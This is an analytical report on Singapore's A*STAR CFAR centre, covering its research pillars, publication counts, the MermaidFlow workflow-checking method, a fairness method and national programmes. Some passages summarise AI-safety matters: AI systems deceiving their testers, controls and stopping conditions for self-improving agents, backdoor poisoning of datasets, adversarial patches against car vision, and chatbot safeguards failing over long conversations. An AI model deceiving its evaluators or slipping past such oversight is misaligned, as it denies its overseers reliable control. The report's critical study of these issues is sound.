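- **Governance and auditing.** The aim is to turn principles into criteria that an auditor can check, including for systems whose training data and internal workings the auditor can't see.

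The biggest change is the attention to what an agent does over many steps. A model that classifies scans can give a wrong answer, but an agent with access to a hospital's computers could act on it. CFAR's scientists also work on this subject outside the centre. A*STAR's *How Can We Trust and Control Agentic AI?* announces a workshop in January 2026, chaired by CFAR's Yin Haiyan, on keeping agents robust, aligned with human values and open to checking.

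The older meaning is still in use, though. A*STAR's *Foundations for Trustworthy and Safe Intelligence Workshop*, the notice for another CFAR event in 2026, gives more space to robust learning, privacy and the stability of large systems. The wording of the pillar also varies. In A*STAR's *Research Pillars* it is "Ethical and Trust AI", and its aim is to make AI safe, fair, explainable and protective of privacy. None of these descriptions mentions that a capable system might deliberately deceive its testers, a central worry in research on catastrophic risk.

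### Building self-improving agents and making them safe

A*STAR argues for doing both in one centre because ethics and trust "cannot be bolted on after the fact". This is a strong argument for agents. Software can reject a dangerous plan before the agent acts if the plan is written as a graph of defined steps, but this is much harder if the plan is loose text. Designers make that choice early, so it helps if they are thinking about safety at the time. Yin, for example, has written several papers on agents with Tsang and also chaired the workshop on controlling them.

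CFAR also probably adds little to the most dangerous capabilities. One of its projects on agentic workflows used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a cost of only a few dollars. This is only partly reassuring, because other developers can apply a published method to much stronger models.

There are reasons to doubt that the safety work will keep up. An agent that checks its own reasoning may repeat the mistake it is looking for. Co-teaching was a response to much the same problem, but the exchange between its two networks helped little once they had become similar. Self-improvement also makes testing harder, because an agent that passes a test today may behave differently after another month of learning. A*STAR accepts this in its auditing plans, where it calls one-off assessment "insufficient" for systems that keep learning.

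Incentives are another concern. Singapore's president spoke of an "inherent tension" between safety and the race to be first to AGI or superintelligence, according to the *Transcript of Speech by President at the Asia Tech x Singapore*, published by his office. He was referring to seven or eight leading companies and their investors. The criticism applies less directly to CFAR, a public research centre, but its mission includes international visibility, which could still lead it to favour impressive agents over slow work on testing them.

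Some scientists would go further and stop the development of superintelligence for now. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) mentions an open letter calling for a temporary prohibition, and prints excerpts from a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about why safety should be the top priority. Supporters of a prohibition would not consider a safety programme in the same building enough. Their objection is weak when applied to a robot that learns to move a box out of its way, but it would be much stronger if CFAR's agents began to improve the models they run on.

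A*STAR's descriptions of the two pillars include no level of capability at which CFAR would add safeguards, no arrangement for outsiders to review its agents and no conditions for stopping a project. CFAR wants to develop permissions, approvals and audits under the Ethical and Trustworthy AI pillar, but A*STAR has not promised to apply them to the centre's own agents. The agency may have unpublished internal rules, and formal thresholds might be excessive for research on 3D editing or robot planning. But in its own account of AI governance, A*STAR says that principles bind only when they become "requirements someone can check", and it has not yet published any such requirement for controlling CFAR's self-improving agents.

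## What the centre has produced and how to judge it

In 2026, four leading conferences on machine learning and language technology accepted 68 papers from CFAR. ICML accepted 28, ICLR 17, EMNLP 12 and NeurIPS 11. The first three counts come from the centre's announcements, *28 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*, *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026* and *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026*, and the NeurIPS count comes from its news page. Smaller numbers at other conferences bring the year's total to at least 117.

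The number of accepted papers shows no steady trend. ICML accepted 28 of the centre's papers in 2026, up from 16 the year before (A*STAR CFAR, *16 Papers Accepted at ICML 2025*, 2025). NeurIPS accepted 11, compared with 14 in 2025 (A*STAR CFAR, *14 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2025*).

Acceptance means that a few reviewers thought a paper good enough for the conference. This screens out weak work, but it is poor evidence that a paper matters. Citations would be a better guide for an outsider. A*STAR publishes a citation score of 1.91, meaning its papers receive 91% more citations than the world average for similar work. But that figure covers the whole agency, including its biomedical research, and no equivalent was found for CFAR.

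A paper also counts in full towards the centre's totals however few of its authors work there. One ICLR paper, on training language models by having them play games against themselves, lists only one current CFAR scientist, Cheston Tan, and one former researcher among its 12 authors. Tsang co-authored 23 of the 70 papers on the AAAI, ICLR, ICML and EMNLP lists, including nine at ICML alone, so he was probably a senior adviser on many of them rather than the person who did most of the work.

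The totals also depend on whom CFAR includes. CFAR's *12 Papers Accepted at AAAI-26* later grew to 13 with a paper by Nancy F. Chen, who now leads a group in the Ethical and Trustworthy AI pillar. Its *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026* grew by one when CFAR added her name to the list. She co-authored half the EMNLP papers. Some of CFAR's growth may therefore come from counting more people, although this accounts for only one of the 12 extra papers at ICML.

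Evidence that others use the centre's work is harder to find. SpecForge, one of the ICML papers, is an open-source tool for training small models that speed up large ones, so outsiders could check whether companies and laboratories have adopted it. CFAR's notice reports SpecForge's speed gains but lists no users.

Events such as CFAR's workshop on trustworthy AI and its November showcase more directly serve the centre's aim of being visible. A*STAR also ran a symposium with talks and demonstrations for visitors to AAAI. Competitions are better evidence of quality because every team faces the same task. In January 2026 CFAR announced that a team called SingaX had come second in a NeurIPS 2025 challenge for embodied agents.

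### Thirteen papers sorted by pillar

A list of titles gives a rough idea of where a centre's effort goes. AAAI-26, a general AI conference held in Singapore in January 2026, accepted 13 papers that A*STAR credits to CFAR. Sorted by title into the four 2026 pillars, with the short summaries used to settle unclear cases, they come out like this:

| Pillar | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Super Intelligence | 3 | Reasoning about procedures; behaviour of groups of agents; factual reasoning across languages |
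| AI for Transdisciplinary Science | 2 | Materials design; storing data in DNA |
| Ethical and Trustworthy AI | 2 | Fooling the vision systems of cars; planting backdoors in training data |
| Optimisation in AI | 4 | Condensing datasets; learning from partly paired data; choosing training examples; vehicle routing |
| No clear pillar | 2 | Rendering 3D scenes; simulating soft objects from video |

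Another reader could easily classify four or five of these papers differently. The paper on cars uses cooperating agents, so it might belong under Agentic Super Intelligence. The one on reasoning across languages aims at factual accuracy, which would suit the trustworthiness pillar. The paper on partly paired data has "robust" in its title, but its summary is about a shortage of matched examples, such as pictures with captions. The work on condensing datasets and choosing examples would once have fitted Sustainable AI, which suggests that some of that programme's work has continued after the name was dropped.

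Only two of the 13 papers directly concern safety, and both present attacks. In one, agents design printed patches that stop a car's software from recognising objects, then choose where to put them. In the other, an attacker intercepts a condensed dataset and adds a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes models trained on the data misbehave. Defenders need to know about such weaknesses, but neither summary describes a defence. A broader definition of safety would also include the papers on factual accuracy and "robust" learning, bringing the total to four.

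Later lists contain more safety work. About five of the 28 ICML papers deal with safety, including one on how a chatbot's safeguards fail over a long conversation and one on defending image-reading models against manipulated pictures. At least four of the 12 EMNLP papers do too.

Sorting by title gives the materials paper, which is a software demonstration, the same weight as a new theory, and it misses applied or confidential work that never reaches a conference. The pillars may also be too recent to be reflected in these papers. A*STAR CFAR's *16 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026* (2026), dated February, still had the old research areas in its menu. A paper that sounds like safety research may use "safety" in an unusual sense, and only a closer reading can settle that.

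### MermaidFlow and the meaning of "safety-constrained"

*MermaidFlow* (2025), a workshop paper from CFAR and two universities, is a good test of the centre's work. A*STAR presents it as a way to make agents' plans verifiable and "safe to evolve". Language models often write plans that don't run, and the paper tackles this problem. In AFlow, an earlier system, the model writes its plan directly as Python code, and only about half of the programs worked.

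MermaidFlow has the model write the plan in Mermaid, a simple text language for flowcharts, then turn it into Python. Each box in the chart is a step, such as a call to a language model in a particular role, a code test or a vote among several answers. Arrows show what passes from one step to the next. A programming problem might go to three solvers, then to a step that combines their answers, then to a test.

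Software checks the chart before anything runs. Mermaid's compiler rejects charts with faulty syntax. A separate checker then confirms that the chart has a start and an end, that every step lies on a path between them, and that every step, including the start and end, is of a permitted type. Any step combining answers must also have at least two inputs. If a chart fails, the model receives the errors and tries again.

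The search for better workflows is evolutionary. The system keeps a history of earlier workflows with their scores and selects parents from it. With t workflows in the history, the chance of selecting workflow i, whose score is sᵢ, is

P(i) = λ/t + (1 − λ) · exp(αsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(αsⱼ).

A high α favours the workflows with the best scores, while λ gives every workflow a minimum chance of being selected. If λ is 0.2 and there are four workflows, that minimum is 5%. The model then writes four variants, usually by changing, adding or removing a step, and occasionally by combining two parent workflows. It picks the variant it rates most promising, and the system runs that variant on practice problems and adds it to the history with its score. In one case, the search combined a workflow that tested its code with another that had a more varied set of solvers.

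The developers compared MermaidFlow with 13 other methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), hard competition problems (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). All the methods used GPT-4o-mini, and the scores are averages over three runs. The table shows GPT-4o-mini by itself and the two strongest competing methods, AFlow and MaAS. Unlike AFlow, MaAS trains a component to choose the workflow.

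| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 87.6% | 46.3% | 87.5% | 70.3% | 72.9% |
| AFlow | 90.1% | 52.8% | 90.1% | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| MaAS | 91.5% | 52.2% | 91.6% | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| MermaidFlow | 92.4% | 55.4% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 80.8% |

MermaidFlow came first on all four benchmarks, but not by much. Its lead on MATH was about 13 of the 486 test problems, and on MBPP it beat MaAS by 0.14 points. The results table doesn't show how much the scores varied between runs, so the smallest leads may be due to chance. More convincingly, over 90% of its workflows became working code. A much stronger model might not need this help, since the gains over the plain model were smallest where that model already did well.

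"Safety-constrained" here means that the search should produce only well-formed workflows, but the method does not fully guarantee this. The rules permit only edits that join steps with matching inputs and outputs, which would keep a valid workflow valid. But a language model makes the edits and can break these rules, and none of the checks listed in the paper compares the output of one step with the input of the next. In the published pseudocode, the system returns the last chart it tried even if every attempt failed the checks. GPT-4o-mini then translates the chart into Python, and the checker is not run on the resulting code.

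A well-formed workflow doesn't make an agent's actions safe. A plan in which one step writes a fraudulent email and the next improves it would pass every check if it had a start, an end and arrows in the right places, because the checks don't cover the instructions given to the model at each step. "Correctness-constrained" would have been a better description. All four benchmarks consist of mathematics and programming problems, so the experiments didn't test this kind of safety either.

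The format could still help with safety, because developers can attach rules to individual steps. PrivAgentFlow, a 2026 paper by Tsang, Ong and four others, does this for agents that use the web. According to A*STAR CFAR, it gives each step a privacy level that controls which sensitive data the step can use. This restricts what an agent can do as well as how its plan looks. CFAR's summary gives no figures for how well the method works.

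### Fairness without knowing who is in which group

In June 2026, A*STAR's research magazine featured a method for making models fairer, in *F(AI)rness without the full picture* (2026). Li, Yao and colleagues first described the method in *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024), and a journal published the paper in 2025.

A model can be accurate on average and still do badly for a minority. The usual remedy is to compare its accuracy across groups, but developers often lack data on gender or race because of privacy rules. Li and colleagues assume only that they know α, the smallest group's share of the data. With 1,000 examples and an α of 5%, every group has at least 50 members, so no group's average error can be higher than the average for the 50 examples with the largest errors. Reducing that average lowers the maximum possible error for the worst-off group, whoever its members are.

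They suggest a way to estimate α without learning anyone's identity for certain. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads they toss again, and say "female" for heads and "male" for tails, so nobody can tell from a single answer whether it was honest. If a share β of the answers is "female", the estimated share of women is 2β − ½. For example, if 40% of the answers are "female", the estimate is 30%.

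Earlier methods gave more weight to examples with large errors. Li and colleagues instead use each example's gradient, which shows how the model's settings would have to change to reduce the error on that example. The method takes the inner product of this gradient and the average gradient of the worst-off examples, which is positive when the two point in similar directions. It then sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to add up to one, so three examples with values of 3, 1 and −2 would get weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An example that the model already handles well can still receive weight if learning from it also improves the model's performance on the worst-off examples.

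The main experiment measured accuracy for the worst-off group on four standard datasets, averaged over ten runs. BPF is the strongest earlier method that works without group data. MMPF uses group data, so its results show roughly how much that data helps.

| Dataset and task | BPF | Li and colleagues | MMPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, income above $50,000 | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Law School, success in the bar exam | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
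| COMPAS, reoffending | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| CelebA, hair colour in photographs | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

The new method beat BPF every time and came close to MMPF. On COMPAS it scored slightly higher than MMPF, but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

These tests used the true α, calculated from group data that a real user wouldn't have. Co-teaching's main experiments had much the same weakness. Equal accuracy is also a narrow idea of fairness. A model could be equally accurate for two groups but wrongly predict reoffending in one and wrongly rule it out in the other. On COMPAS, the fairer model was still wrong about a third of the time.

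The method partly continues Tsang's work on weak supervision. It handles missing information and adjusts how much the model learns from each example, although the missing information is group membership rather than the answer the model has to learn. Co-teaching treats a large error as a sign of a wrong label and drops the example, whereas here a large error may indicate someone the model serves poorly. Mislabelled examples also have large errors, so the method could amplify their influence. Li and colleagues therefore offer a variant that first removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest.

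The paper's first three authors, Jing Li, Yinghua Yao and Yuangang Pan, all took doctorates at Tsang's former university in Sydney before they joined CFAR in Singapore. Tsang is fifth of the six authors. The feature mentions no organisation that uses the method, and the team is still trying to reduce how much computing the method needs.

Recruitment is the feature's first example of bias, but none of the four datasets concerns hiring. Another CFAR paper at EMNLP tests for bias in hiring. The researchers made 4,100 versions of 100 neutral CVs, adding subtle cues to ethnicity and gender, and gave them to 18 language models. A*STAR CFAR reports that the models detected the cues and treated the groups differently. This study may be more useful to a Singaporean employer who is considering using a chatbot to screen applicants.

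### The national programmes

A*STAR gives Tsang a leading part in three national programmes. Since 2024 he has led an initiative on trustworthy foundation models within the National Multimodal Large Language Model Programme. The whole programme, which trains AI specialists and builds models for the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia, has a budget of S$70 million over two years, according to A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023). The announcement doesn't mention Tsang or give a separate budget for work on trust.

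Its plans for that work, also brief, are to better understand how language models work and to research safety, alignment and governance. No published results or outside evaluation of Tsang's initiative have been found, and it is unclear how his part fared after the original two years.

More is public about AI Singapore's materials challenge, which asked researchers to use AI to find materials that are 50% lighter but work at least as well. A*STAR says that Tsang "oversees" the challenge, but AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) lists him as the leader of one of the two winning projects, with Bo An of Nanyang Technological University leading the other. Tsang may have taken on a wider role since then, but the funder's account suggests that A*STAR overstates his role.

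His project uses generative AI to design lightweight composites and high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in similar proportions. It could receive up to S$4 million over three years. The S$20 million in the announcement covers five teams, three of which were working on a separate challenge about driverless cars' vision systems. Singapore's defence ministry and its research laboratory, DSO, helped set both challenges, and the results are meant for military as well as civilian use.

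This is the best outside test of Tsang's applied work, because the funders set a numerical target and planned an evaluation near the end of the three years. Successful teams could then receive up to S$5 million more. The awards date from July 2023, so a decision was due around mid-2026, but no announcement has been found.

The project may have produced GenMatLab, software shown at AAAI-26 that lets materials scientists start from the properties they want and search for a material that has them. Another possible product is a paper on AI for materials in *Nature Communications*, which CFAR announced in August 2026. A*STAR hasn't said publicly whether either came from the grant, and no report of a new material that meets the 50% target has surfaced.

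Least is known about the Maritime AI Programme, for which no budget, results or independent review has been found. A*STAR says Tsang oversees it too, but its magazine names Xiuju Fu, a scientist at the Institute of High Performance Computing, as the programme's director. She works on maritime data, models and applications. Tsang may supervise the programme while Fu runs it, in which case she would deserve most of the credit for any results.
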